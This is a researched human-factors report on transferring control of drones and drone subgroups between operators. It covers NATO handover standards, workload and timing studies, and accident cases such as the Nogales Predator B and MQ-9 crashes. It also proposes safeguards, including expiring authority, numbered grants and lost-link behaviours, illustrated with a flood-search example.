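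NATO's definition of handover covers the aircraft, the payload and the data link, so two bases that agree to "hand over drone 10" should say which of these they mean. The one-leader rule then applies to each function separately, with one leader for the flight and one for the camera.

Even so, the two functions can interfere with each other. A camera operator may steer an aircraft indirectly if its software adjusts the flight path to keep the picture steady, as Tvaryanas (2006) points out in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*, a review for the US Air Force. One control station for the Predator aircraft addressed this by letting the pilot mark out an area in which the camera operator had limited control of the aircraft. For drone 10, the commander could likewise give the second leader the camera and limited control of the drone within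 a box of airspace clear of the power line.

Under the standard, a control station asks for control with an authorisation request, and the system on the aircraft's side returns an authorisation response. They can exchange these two messages, but not flight commands, before they have an authorised connection. Once they have one, the station may send only the messages its authorised level allows. If the second leader's station has only level 3, it can't send drone 10 a steering command, even by mistake.

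The standard also helps the receiving station prepare. Stations share a channel, so one station can follow the exchanges between another station and its aircraft. The second leader's station could therefore keep its information about drone 10 up to date before anyone asks for a handover. The channel does not guarantee delivery, so the standard provides a separate acknowledgement for messages that need one.

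NATO also recommends that whoever controls an aircraft should control at least one of its onboard radio terminals. Otherwise, a leader could have the right to command an aircraft while someone else controlled the only means of reaching it.

Besides compatible equipment, a successful handover depends on the operators' skills and each country's procedures, which NATO leaves outside the standard. Levels 3 to 5 also assume that the countries have already agreed to let a unit operate another's aircraft. The two flood bases would need a similar agreement about which drones the second leader may request, and for what. Others, including the U.S. Army, have built on the standard. The Army's own protocols describe a more robust handover process that lets one party deal with many platforms at the same time.

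### Who should take the aircraft?

Most of the detailed advice on choosing a receiver comes from Wolter and Davikoff's study. Over eight days, 13 experts discussed 25 scenarios in which one pilot was in charge of several aircraft. The researchers showed them animated pictures and suggested arrangements such as one pilot for five aircraft or two pilots for five. In one scenario, a pilot had one aircraft approaching a busy airport, another 50 nautical miles from a small airport and a third just departing when one of the three met a developing storm. Only two scenarios were specifically about handovers, but handovers came up in nearly all of them.

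The system did not yet exist, so the experts gave informed opinions without flying anything. Their answers are still useful because some of the experts had flown uncrewed aircraft and some had spent decades passing flights from one controller to another.

One proposal for handing over an aircraft is to seat pilots in groups by region. Before a planned handover, the incoming pilot could look over a colleague's shoulder and would already know the weather and traffic. The arrangement is meant to ensure that the incoming pilot knows the aircraft's situation and the surrounding airspace, and has time for more work.

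For an unplanned handover, the group imagined software that would track every pilot's workload, either by calculating it from the flights and conditions or by asking the pilots. When a pilot needed to give up an aircraft, the software would list the best candidates to take it. Pilots could set their own limits and review a flight before accepting it. The group gave little support to keeping supervisors or spare pilots on standby for troubled aircraft, because that would use up the staff the arrangement was meant to save. A rescue service might still choose to keep people on standby for a few dangerous hours.

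A simple calculation shows why the receiver's workload matters so much. Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, treat a pilot as a server in a queue, like a shop with one till. Tasks arrive at random, and the pilot deals with them one at a time. If the pilot is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before the pilot starts on a task is:

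average wait = average time per task × ρ/(1 − ρ)

In the flood search, each drone needs 20 seconds of attention at a time and takes up a seventh of its leader's time. The formula then gives these waits:

| Drones under one leader | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 57% | 27 seconds |
| 5 | 71% | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 86% | 120 seconds |

When a leader with three drones accepts two more, all five wait more than three times as long as before. If two leaders, each with three drones, took one more apiece, the wait would rise only to 27 seconds, but the commander would have to brief two people.

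Saephan and Sadler admit that the model's assumptions are restrictive. With so few drones, real waits would probably be shorter, because a drone that is already waiting usually doesn't create another request. But the steep rise in waits near full workload is realistic, so the nearest leader can be a bad choice.

As in the OFFSET exercise, the number of aircraft alone is a poor guide to workload. Saephan and Sadler cite NASA's working group, which suggested that the number of problems needing a person's help matters more.

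### Which aircraft should the busy pilot give away?

When one aircraft was in trouble, the pilots in Wolter and Davikoff's study at first largely preferred to keep it and hand over normal ones, rather than pass it to someone who could give it full attention.

Their reason was that problems take time to explain. A new pilot needs longer to build an accurate picture of an abnormal flight, and an emergency may not leave enough time. Suppose the commander needs 90 seconds to explain drone 7's failing compass and 15 to describe a drone on an ordinary search. Handing over three ordinary drones takes 45 seconds, half as long as handing over drone 7, and frees three sevenths of the commander's time.

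The pilots made an exception for complex airspace. A normal aircraft approaching a major airport may need quick, frequent decisions and be harder to explain than a troubled one cruising far from other traffic, so it could be safer to keep the normal aircraft and hand over the troubled one. The preference therefore depends more on how long an aircraft's situation takes to explain and how soon it needs the next decision than on whether it has a fault.

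This reasoning is persuasive, but the study did not test it. One possible drawback is that the pilot who keeps a failing aircraft may have misunderstood the fault. A simulation could test this by having some pilots keep the failing aircraft and others hand it over, then comparing how the flights end.

The experts also discussed sharing tasks, which can sometimes replace a handover. A colleague would take over a demanding task for a few minutes while the pilot kept control of the aircraft. In the flood search, another person could talk to the helicopter crew while the commander deals with drone 7. This avoids a full briefing, but both people still need to know who gives the drone its orders.

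### When should the handover happen?

The experts agreed that planned handovers should happen between phases of flight. They also wanted them in quiet places, such as near the boundary between two air traffic sectors but before the first radio call to the next sector. Air traffic controllers similarly transfer a flight when they're confident that it won't need an instruction right away, which gives the next controller time to look at it.

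A good time to hand a search drone to a new leader is after it finishes searching one farm and before it starts the next. Halfway through a descent towards a barn would be a poor time, because the new leader might have to make a decision within seconds.

Unplanned handovers also go better if they start early. The experts suggested that dispatchers could warn pilots about bad weather, heavy traffic or a closed runway, so the pilots could hand over some aircraft before becoming overloaded. A pilot whose aircraft was flying ahead of a colleague's on the same route could give the colleague similar warnings.

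Fatigue also limits how long an operator should work before handing over. Tvaryanas concluded from studies of shift work that operators should ideally change after six to ten hours. In one study of Predator crews, reaction times rose by 7.1% to 17.8% over an eight-hour shift, and 92% of the operators reported moderate to total boredom. In experiments with monitoring tasks, attention declined after only 20 to 35 minutes.

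Short shifts would keep people more alert but require more handovers, and after each one the new operator is briefly less aware of the situation. Handing over every half hour would probably do more harm than good, especially if the outgoing commander had to explain twelve drones each time. Short breaks might relieve some of the boredom without changing the leader, if a colleague kept watch and called the commander back when necessary.

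Distance can also determine when control is transferred. Some of the military aircraft that Tvaryanas reviewed needed manual control for take-off and landing, which doesn't work well when a satellite link delays the signal by more than a second. A crew near the runway therefore handled take-off and landing, and passed the aircraft to a distant station for the rest of the mission. NATO's separation of levels 4 and 5 is useful here because the distant crew needs only level 4. Such transfers had already contributed to several accidents, but Tvaryanas found no human-factors studies of them in uncrewed aircraft at the time.

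### What simulations have measured

Later, in *Streamlining Tactical Operator Handoffs During Multi-Vehicle Applications*, NASA researchers Chandarana, Sadler and colleagues observed operators temporarily passing aircraft to each other during simulated emergencies. The operators used either a manual method or a tool that made it easy to select and group aircraft, whether normal or in trouble. The researchers also varied the number of emergencies.

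Operators handed over aircraft more often when there were more emergencies and when they had the tool. They felt more comfortable with the tool and felt they could take longer to resolve an emergency. They completed their secondary tasks even during emergencies.

These results support the experts' view that people will hand over aircraft when they have too much to do, and that software makes this easier. But more handovers are not necessarily better, because each one gives somebody else more work. According to the queue calculation, a busy receiver can become much slower after accepting just one or two aircraft. Designers should therefore measure how the whole team performs, including the receivers.

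Feeling able to take longer helps if the commander can now think carefully about drone 7's compass while colleagues look after the other drones, but it could be dangerous if drone 7 has only two minutes of charge to spare.

In *Interface Design to Support Transfer of Tactical Control (ToTC) in Distributed Teams*, Oldham, Ruff and colleagues (2024) developed three interfaces for teams that share vehicles but work in different places, including a tile for requesting a transfer and an enhanced tile for each vehicle's status. With a request tile like this, the second leader could ask for drone 10 without interrupting the commander by radio.

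Some evidence on spoken confirmation also comes from Saephan and Sadler, who used data from a September 2022 experiment in which 12 licensed pilots supervised either 4 or 12 simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. The pilots communicated with air traffic control by radio, text message or both. They did not hand over any aircraft, but a spoken handover would rely on the same kind of exchange, in which one person calls, the other answers and the first reads the answer back.

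With 12 air taxis, the pilots' workload ratings were near the top of the scale. Voice was the fastest method but had the most errors. Pilots often used the wrong call sign or radio frequency, even with only four aircraft, so a smaller team would not eliminate these errors.

The average spoken exchange took about 14 seconds. In the recordings that Saephan and Sadler analysed, pilots failed to read back the answer in 26 of 1,117 exchanges, or 2.3%. Handing over a team of twelve drones needs at least twelve exchanges. If missed readbacks were just as common in handovers and occurred independently, about one shift change in four would include at least one. The exchanges would also take nearly three minutes, not counting any briefing. This is a good reason to have each drone report its new leader automatically and to use speech for information that the software doesn't have.

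### Passing a drone between helicopters

Shephard Media's *Royal Navy helicopter crews transfer control of UAS in European first* describes a 2023 trial in which operators in two crewed aircraft exchanged control of a small quadcopter during a live flight. The British defence company QinetiQ ran the trial, called Project DATUM, and presented the exchange as a first for Britain and Europe.

The crews came from 744 Naval Air Squadron, which tests helicopters and their equipment. After a short training programme, they sent mission instructions to the quadcopter from an application on ordinary tablets connected by radio. QinetiQ's software managed the same mission in a parallel simulation, and the company planned to compare the two sets of data.

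The crews therefore exchanged the ability to give the quadcopter tasks. This is more than control of a camera but less than full control, which would also include launch and landing. It is easier to transfer than manual flying, because a drone that steers itself can keep flying safely while the leaders change. Someone taking over manual controls has to match the previous pilot's stick and throttle settings, or the aircraft may lurch at the handover.

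The trial is good evidence that such an exchange can work in flight with equipment a crew can carry on board. It is much weaker evidence of how often the exchange would fail in regular use, because Shephard Media gives no figures for errors, delays or workload. Helicopter crews also have their own aircraft to fly, so they need a quick way to refuse a drone. A crew about to land on a ship's deck should be able to do so with one touch, and the drone should stay with its current leader until another crew accepts it.

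## What has gone wrong when control changed hands?

In most of the handover accidents that investigators have described, the new crew took over without knowing the true state of the aircraft or of their own controls. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, reviewed several of these accidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and found transfer problems in almost every uncrewed aircraft system. These crews flew one large aircraft at a time, and a commander who takes over a drone while watching eleven others has less time to check its settings.

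### Two Hunters and Helios

The US Army's Hunter drone needed two kinds of pilot. An external pilot stood outside and flew it by sight with a hand-held control box during take-off and landing. Between take-off and landing, an internal pilot in the control station set its heading, speed and height with knobs and dials, which normally worked through the autopilot.

Before one flight of a Hunter drone, a maintenance worker turned off the autopilot and forgot to turn it back on. The external pilot took off without using it, so he or she had no reason to notice. The internal pilot then took over and assumed that the autopilot was working. The drone lost height without the internal pilot noticing, and crashed. The external pilot could have found the problem by trying the autopilot for a few seconds before the transfer. A better briefing would not have helped, because neither pilot knew that the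 autopilot was off.

In the other Hunter accident, one external pilot handed control of the aircraft to another during training. The receiving pilot skipped some checks of the control box, apparently assuming that it was ready, and didn't notice that a switch was in the wrong position. Williams doesn't say whether the first pilot knew about the switch, or what the aircraft did next.

Helios, a research aircraft designed for long flights at very high altitude, broke apart in turbulence in June 2003. Its pilot had become increasingly overloaded over the previous ten minutes, partly because a handover was approaching. Williams describes no wrong assumption by the receiving crew, so the handover mattered mainly because it added to the pilot's workload.

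A quieter handover probably would not have saved Helios. The turbulence was stronger than the aircraft could withstand. The pilot's panel accepted only autopilot commands, so the pilot could not steady the aircraft directly, and the panel was not designed to show that the aircraft was about to go out of control. Still, Tvaryanas called the transfer of control a critical phase of flight with a potentially high workload, which is a good reason to postpone a routine handover in bad weather.

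### An engine-stop order that reached the wrong aircraft

The US Army lost a Shadow aircraft because of an order meant for another Shadow, which had been damaged when its automatic landing system failed. The ground crew sent that aircraft an order to stop its engine, but the accident had also damaged the antenna, so the order never arrived. The station's software kept the order open while it waited for an acknowledgement.

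The same station then took over a second Shadow that was approaching to land. This aircraft received the waiting order, its engine stopped, and it crashed too.

The second Shadow was working when it was handed over, and the danger came from the order still waiting in the receiving station. The crew there knew they had sent the order but apparently assumed that it no longer mattered. According to Williams, they had skipped some checklist items before the transfer, and their display did not clearly show that the order was still waiting. He reports that the accident was classified as both a procedural error and a display design problem.

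Keeping an order open can help when the radio is unreliable. If drone 9 flies behind a ridge and misses an order to climb, the station can send it again without the commander having to notice. But the order has to apply only to drone 9. Williams doesn't describe the format of the Shadow's messages, but the second aircraft could not have obeyed the order if the system had checked which aircraft the order was for.

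Suppose drone 4 tips over on landing with its motors running, and the impact breaks its antenna. A safer order would look like this:

- Drone: 4
- Action: stop motors
- Sent: 14:02:10
- Invalid after: 14:02:40

At 14:05 the commander takes over drone 10 from the second leader. If the station repeats the old order, drone 10 ignores it because it carries another drone's name. The handover numbers described in the previous section alone would not be enough, because drones 4 and 10 might both be on their third handover and accept the same number.

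An order needs an expiry time as well as a drone's name. Suppose someone replaces drone 4's antenna and launches it again an hour later. The name on the old order still matches, so without an expiry time the order could stop the motors in the air. The drone itself should check the time, in case the order arrives after the station has cancelled it.

An expired order creates a different risk on the ground. At 14:02:40, drone 4's propellers may still be turning, and someone may be walking over to pick it up. The station therefore has to warn the commander that the drone never confirmed the order. The commander can then send a new order or tell people to stay away. It would also make sense for the station to list every unconfirmed order before it takes over another drone, and to require the commander to cancel or renew each one.

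The right expiry time depends on the order. Thirty seconds may suit an order to stop the motors, while an order to return home could stay valid for several minutes. Each of these limits applies to a single order, but if the leader's authority expired, that would affect every order from that leader.

### The lever that stopped two engines

In July 2004, the crew of an Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, moved control to the right console after the left one failed. The change took long enough for the aircraft to begin its lost-link routine, and when the right console came online, the engine shut down. Observers told Williams that a fuel switch on that console had been in the wrong position. The crew had presumably assumed that the console was ready to fly the aircraft. The pilot restarted the engine using a checklist and climbed back to the original altitude.

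A Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. The *Brief of Accident* (2007) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a detailed account.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the aircraft from one while a camera operator used the other. One lever had different functions on the two consoles:

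| Lever position | When the console flies the aircraft | When the console runs the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. That was harmless until the console took over the flying.

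The pilot's console had failed to connect to the aircraft before take-off. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, which seemed to solve the problem. The accident pilot took over for a second turn at 03:00, and the console's data froze shortly afterwards. The pilot decided to move to the camera console.

The checklist required pilots in both seats and matching controls on both consoles. The pilot later said he had been in a hurry and had not used it. He checked the ignition and the stability system on the camera console but not the fuel lever. The technician was supposed to help with the checklist but didn't. The pilot was allowed to fly only with an instructor in the station, but the instructor was in another building.

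Control moved to another console at 03:32:57. One second later the system recorded the lever in the engine-stop position, and an engine-out warning appeared three seconds after that. The station used the same warning sound for every fault, and the technician thought it was for the loss of a satellite link.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The technician then switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link routine, climb to 15,000 feet and follow a stored route. That would have been reasonable with a working engine, but this aircraft could not climb. It had also shut down its satellite link to save battery power. It sank below the reach of the ground station's radio and crashed about 15 minutes later. Nobody was hurt, although the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) puts the crash site within 100 yards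 of a house.

Guzzetti and Schulze (2008), two NTSB staff members, add in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the camera console had not frozen. The pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly. The wrong lever position stopped the engine, and the unclear warning made the mistake much harder to correct.

The pilot's background helps explain the mistake. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. His training records showed that he had completed neither the ground nor the flight modules on handovers.

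The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. It also blamed repeated console failures, poor maintenance and weak oversight by the operator. A log in the station listed 16 freezes since December 2005, and Guzzetti and Schulze write that the operator had come to accept them as routine.

Of the NTSB's 22 recommendations, 17 went to Customs and Border Protection and five to the FAA. Those most relevant to handovers asked Customs and Border Protection to:

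- have the manufacturer change the system so that nobody could stop the engine by accident
- provide clear warnings in order of urgency
- find and fix the cause of the frozen consoles
- make it possible to restart the engine during the lost-link routine without a direct radio link
- train pilots properly in emergency procedures
- keep a backup pilot, or someone equally able to help, readily available.

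Changing the lever is probably the most valuable of these measures because it does not rely on a hurried person remembering a step. The same kind of shutdown on the Altair nearly two years earlier was a warning, though a pilot with a checklist managed to undo it.

### Did the same causes persist?

A US Air Force MQ-9, the military name for the Predator B, crashed in Nevada on 5 December 2012 after a pilot took control from a console with an incorrectly set throttle. According to the Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, crews had used the console for another aircraft, the MQ-1, and someone set the throttle incorrectly while converting it for the MQ-9. The pilot didn't run the relevant checklists before taking control. Later in the flight, with the autopilot's altitude hold off, the throttle commanded reverse thrust in every position except fully forward.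 The pilot thought there was an engine problem, turned for home and let the aircraft slow until it stalled because its wings no longer produced enough lift.

A similar throttle error destroyed another MQ-9 on 24 November 2015, this time within moments of a handover. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft's generator had failed, leaving it on battery power. Its home base was 80 minutes away and another base was 20, so the crew arranged for the nearer base to land it. The original crew passed on the required information and completed their emergency checklists. The receiving crew was responsible for checking its own station.

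As soon as the receiving crew took over, the aircraft went into reverse thrust, slowed to about 75 knots and stalled. The receiving crew typed a request to "take it back", but the aircraft fell about 8,000 feet in under a minute while neither crew had control. The first crew regained the link, found that the flight control units had failed, and steered the aircraft into unpopulated ground. The receiving crew then reported that its throttle calibration had been wrong. The board could not interview that crew, so nobody established how the mistake happened.

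A crash on 7 June 2016 involved a stored setting and a pilot who was trying to complete the handover checklist. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the sequence:

1. The crew took over an MQ-9 at 8,500 feet. Their station had a stored minimum altitude of 9,000 feet, which they hadn't noticed.
2. About a minute later, following the checklist, they changed the heading for a lost link. Changing one stored value sent all of them to the aircraft, so it began to climb.
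3. The pilot thought something had gone wrong and switched to a manual mode, which also turned off the stall protection.
4. He worked out the cause of the climb within seconds and reduced power to descend, but left the nose pointing up.
5. He went back to the checklist and missed the stall warnings. The aircraft hit the ground about two and a half minutes after the handover.

The two crews had discussed the handover by telephone, but no rule required them to compare minimum altitudes. The pilot was a qualified instructor with 767 hours on the MQ-9, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The board fairly blamed him for putting the checklist ahead of flying the aircraft, but the design also contributed, because a crew that changes one value should not unknowingly send several others.

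The RQ-4B Global Hawk is much more autonomous than the MQ-9, yet one crashed after a handover on 6 August 2021. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, a workstation froze and the aircraft started home on a stored route, but it did not descend as planned because the first crew had not cut its link to the aircraft in time. A second crew then reconnected, but AviationPros reports that neither its pilot nor its instructor knew the aircraft was 4,000 feet too high and had missed its approach. The pilot sent an altitude command when the aircraft needed a new route. The aircraft overshot the base and crashed nearly seven miles away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*.

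Automation reduces the need to match levers, but the new crew still has to know what the aircraft is doing. The MQ-9 crashes are weaker evidence about new systems because they involve the same family of aircraft as the Nogales crash. All these later cases come from the US Air Force, so they don't show whether civil operators or other armed forces have solved the problem.

These ten cases can't be turned into an accident rate, because they could come from ten thousand handovers or ten million. Expensive crashes are also more likely to be reported. Williams learned about the Altair shutdown through a personal communication, and similar incidents that ended safely may have left no public record. The NTSB recommended that operators report every safety-related incident to the FAA within 30 days. That would help count the failures, but calculating a rate would also require the number of successful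 handovers.

### Which remedies fit which causes?

Most of the accidents had more than one cause, so some appear twice in this table.

| Cause | Accidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or mismatched settings at the receiving station | Second Hunter, Altair, Nogales, MQ-9 in 2012, 2015 and 2016 | Link the consoles and compare settings before the transfer |
| Receiver did not know the aircraft's condition | First Hunter, Global Hawk | Show faults, height and current route before the transfer |
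| Order left over from before | Shadow | Name the aircraft, set an expiry time and list unconfirmed orders |
| High workload during the handover | Helios, MQ-9 in 2016 | Postpone the handover, or have one person fly while another does the checks |
| Skipped checks | Second Hunter, Shadow, Nogales, MQ-9 in 2012 | Have software run the checks and stop the transfer if one fails |

Linked consoles are Williams's own proposal. Before a transfer, the two stations would follow a procedure to match every setting on the receiving station to the sending one, with data passing directly between them or through the aircraft. Williams reports no test of it, and the accident investigations didn't test remedies either. The table therefore lists sensible proposals whose benefits nobody has measured in these cases.

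Linking would probably have prevented the 2016 crash by replacing the stored minimum altitude. At Nogales the pilot's console had frozen, so copying from it might have failed or produced old data. The aircraft would have been a better source, because it could report whether its fuel valve was open. Software also can't move an ordinary lever, so it would have to ignore the lever or block the transfer until someone moved it.

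The throttle errors of 2012 and 2015 are harder to catch. Two throttles can be in the same position and still produce different commands if one is wrongly calibrated, so the software would have to compare the commands themselves. In the first Hunter accident, copying settings would not have restored an autopilot that maintenance had switched off.

Blocking a transfer can be dangerous too. If a console has frozen or a battery is running out, the crew may have to transfer control despite an imperfect match. The override warning should then give the specific consequence, such as "the engine will stop", because a pilot in a hurry may dismiss a general warning.

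The real-world evidence on checklists is mixed. The Altair pilot used one to restart the engine. Crews at Nogales and in the 2012 crash had suitable checklists and didn't follow them, while the pilot in 2016 concentrated on his checklist at the wrong moment. Accident reports rarely mention successful checks, so we can't tell from these cases how many crashes checklists prevent. But the cases do show that a commander working alone should not have to read through a long list while watching the drone. Software can compare most of the settings and show only the differences.

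The comparison has to come before the transfer. A harmless test order afterwards would have been too late at Nogales, where the engine-out warning appeared within four seconds. Keeping the old leader ready to take the aircraft back also offers only limited protection. The MQ-9 crew in 2015 regained control, but only after the fall had damaged the aircraft. A small search drone would have even less time, because if its motors stopped at 60 metres it would hit the ground in about three and a half seconds.

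## How does a commander lose control of a subgroup, and what prevents it?

A commander can lose a subgroup without anyone trying to hand it over. The radio may fail, the group may be claimed by two leaders or by none, the commander may be watching something else, or one agent's mistake may spread to the rest. Most safeguards have to be in place before take-off, because a commander who has lost a group often can't send it anything.

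### When the radio link breaks

A lost link is a break in communication between an agent and its leader, and every agent needs programmed behaviour for it. Lost links can be routine. Adams and colleagues explain that the OFFSET vehicles periodically lost contact with their base station because they needed a clear line of sight to it.

CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide for pilots, lists hovering, returning home and landing among the common automatic responses to losing the control link. A drone can also continue its task. Any of these may suit a single drone, but a ridge can cut off all four drones in the valley group at once, and all four then respond the same way.

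| Behaviour | What the valley group does | Risk for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keeps searching the farms | If a helicopter arrives, the commander can't move any of the four out of its way |
| Hold | Hovers in place | All four run down their batteries together and search nothing |
| Return | Flies home over the ridge | Four drones crowd onto one route, and nobody watches the valley |
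| Land | Comes down at once | Some drones may land in floodwater, and a crew has to fetch the rest |

Suppose each valley drone has 60% charge and must leave for home at 36%. Hovering uses 4% per minute, so the group can hold for six minutes. If the link is still down by then, all four have to leave together.

Returning home wastes search time when the outage is short. If the link comes back after a minute, each drone has flown a minute towards home and needs another minute to fly back to its search area, so the group loses eight drone-minutes of searching.

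A sequence of responses usually makes more sense. The valley group could continue for two minutes and then climb, since height may restore a clear path over the hills. The drones would then go home one at a time, each at a different height, starting with the one with the least charge. If they leave a minute apart, the last drone hovers for three extra minutes and uses 12% of its battery, so it needs at least 48% when the first one leaves.

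The commander can't tell a drone behind a hill from one that has crashed, because reports stop arriving from both. Each vehicle's icon on the OFFSET display showed whether current reports were arriving. A display could also draw a growing circle around the drone's last known position. At ten metres per second, the drone could be anywhere within 600 metres of that position after a minute, and the commander would know to keep a helicopter out of that area.

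### When both halves of a team replan

A ridge can also separate one group of drones from another. If the drones can change their own plan, each group may then start planning without the other.

Suppose drone 7, in the town group, is flying to a school on top of the ridge when the valley group loses contact with the rest of the team. The valley group's software stops receiving reports from drone 7, treats it as lost and sends drone 10 to the school. Drone 7 is still working, so two drones descend towards the same roof from opposite sides.

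The opposite can happen if the link breaks while a task is being reassigned. The allocation software at the western base orders drone 6 to leave a chapel and drone 11 to replace it. Drone 6 receives its order and leaves, but the ridge blocks the order to drone 11. The commander's screen shows drone 11 on its way to the chapel, but no drone is going there.

To prevent this gap, drone 6 could keep the chapel until drone 11 confirms that it has accepted. But if drone 11 accepts and the ridge blocks its confirmation, both drones go to the chapel. More confirmations don't solve this, because the last message can always get lost. Designers therefore have to choose between risking a gap and risking that two drones do the same task. Two drones looking for the same family is better than none, but for a routine photograph, a gap is better than a possible collision.

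Dividing the area in advance makes both mistakes less likely. During a split, the valley group could take only tasks east of the ridge and the other eight drones only tasks to the west, with every task on the ridge assigned to one side beforehand. But if the whole valley group has crashed, no drone covers the east until somebody notices. The commander could allow the western group to send a drone across after a set time, such as ten minutes.

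Another option is to let only a majority of the original team change the shared plan. If a team of twelve drones split into groups of eight and four, only the group of eight could replan, so there would never be two new plans. But if the team split six and six, neither half could replan.

### Authority that expires

The second leader may still have a clear signal to the valley group and try to take it over. If the commander regains contact a moment later, both may give the group orders. The group gets no orders if each assumes that the other is in charge.

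Authority that expires can settle this even if the two leaders can't talk to each other. Computer engineers use the same method, called a lease, to stop two machines from changing the same data. Suppose the commander's authority over the valley group lasts 60 seconds from its last renewal, and the commander's station renews it automatically every five seconds. Suppose also that any two clocks in the team may differ by up to five seconds.

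1. At 14:00:00 the station sends a renewal that is valid until 14:01:00.
2. At 14:00:03 the hills cut the group off, and no further renewals arrive.
3. At 14:01:00 by the eastern base's clock, drone 11's clock may still read 14:00:55, so drone 11 would still obey the commander.
4. At 14:01:05 every clock in the team has passed 14:01:00, and the second leader can take the group.

The second leader therefore has to wait 65 seconds from the last renewal. Taking over at 61 seconds could split the group, because some drones would accept the new leader while others still obeyed the old one. The drones can report to the eastern base when the commander's authority expires, so the second leader knows when to take over.

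Each renewal has to include the time the station sent it. If the drones counted from when they received it, a relay that held the message for ten seconds would extend the commander's authority by ten seconds.

For about a minute after the break, no leader can redirect the group, and it relies on its lost-link behaviour. A shorter period of authority would shorten this gap, but the leader's authority over the group would also expire during brief outages. Suppose the ridge causes 40 outages of 10 seconds, 12 of 30 seconds and three of 90 seconds in a day.

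| Authority lasts | Second leader waits | Outages that drop the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 25 seconds | 15 |
| 60 seconds | 65 seconds | 3 |
| 120 seconds | 125 seconds | 0 |

The commander loses control of the valley group 15 times with the shortest period, and in 12 of those cases the link would have returned within half a minute. The longest period prevents every loss caused by the ridge, but if the commander's station loses power, the group could fly another 1.25 kilometres before anyone may take over. A rescue service should therefore measure its typical outages before choosing the period.

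### Numbered grants of authority

Expiry relies on clocks, which can be wrong by more than the margin allowed. The handover numbers that let a drone reject late orders can also cover this case. Suppose the commander held the valley group under grant 7 and the second leader takes it under grant 8. Once a drone has received grant 8, it rejects any order with a lower number.

The commander's link then returns at 14:02. Drone 9's clock is two minutes slow, so by its clock the commander's authority is still valid. But drone 9 rejects the commander's orders because they carry the number 7.

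The numbers protect only drones that have received the new grant. If drone 12 was behind a barn and missed grant 8, it would still accept grant 7 until that grant expired. A team therefore needs both grant numbers and expiry times.

The two leaders must also never issue the same number, so the commander could use odd numbers and the second leader even ones. Neither should issue a new number while the other's authority is valid, or either could take over the group at any time.

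A drone that rejects an order should report who its current leader is. Otherwise the commander may think the drone is faulty and keep repeating the order. Either leader should probably also be able to make a drone hold its position when another aircraft approaches, whatever the number. That exception should not extend to stopping the motors, because a leftover engine-stop order destroyed the second Shadow.

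If the second leader doesn't take the group after 65 seconds, it has no leader, and the expiry doesn't trigger an alert. The eastern base should show a clear warning that the valley group is free, and the second leader should have to accept or decline the group.

### Blaming one drone or the whole group

A commander can lose track of a subgroup while dealing with something else, even with a perfect radio link. *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024) describes a NASA experiment on this problem. Participants watch recordings of several vehicles, a memory task interrupts them, and researchers question them at random moments to test whether they still know what is going on.

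A commander can also misjudge how far a drone fault extends. *System-Wide Error Attribution in Multi-Vehicle Operations*, a NASA poster by Biltekoff, Chancey and Politowicz (2024), describes two such mistakes. An operator may ground working vehicles after blaming a whole group for one vehicle's fault, or leave unsafe vehicles in the air after blaming one component for a wider fault.

Suppose drone 6 reports a sheep as a person. If its lens is dirty, only drone 6 has a problem. If all twelve drones received new image software that morning, they may all make the same mistake.

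Blaming too many drones also wastes the commander's attention. If each drone in a group of four sends one picture a minute and each picture takes ten seconds to check, checking only the faulty drone takes ten seconds of every minute. Checking all four takes 40 seconds, which leaves 20 for the other eight drones.

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment on this with 161 students. Each supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. Participants could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some participants all four drones were always right, while for others the first drone was right only 70% of the time. Half the participants learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer.

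Without that information, people who had the unreliable drone trusted all four drones about equally and checked their labels about equally often. With it, their trust ratings better matched each drone's accuracy, but the information improved their performance much less. People may therefore know which drone is faulty and still not make full use of the others.

Jackson (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller team. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

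Experienced pilots may be better at separating reliable drones from unreliable ones. In *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024), Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory discusses an experiment in which 13 fighter pilots each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. They monitored four drones for errors and chose one for a strike, and four of the scenarios included an unreliable drone. The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different abilities made no significant difference either.

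With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and Lyons calls for replication. The pilots also differed from the students in experience and task, so we can't tell which explains the result. A rescue service that trains new commanders should probably plan for the students' mistake.

All three experiments tested only the mistake of blaming too many drones. The other drones were reliable, so distrusting them was always wrong. The experiments therefore can't show how often people miss a fault that several drones share, which could be the more dangerous mistake.

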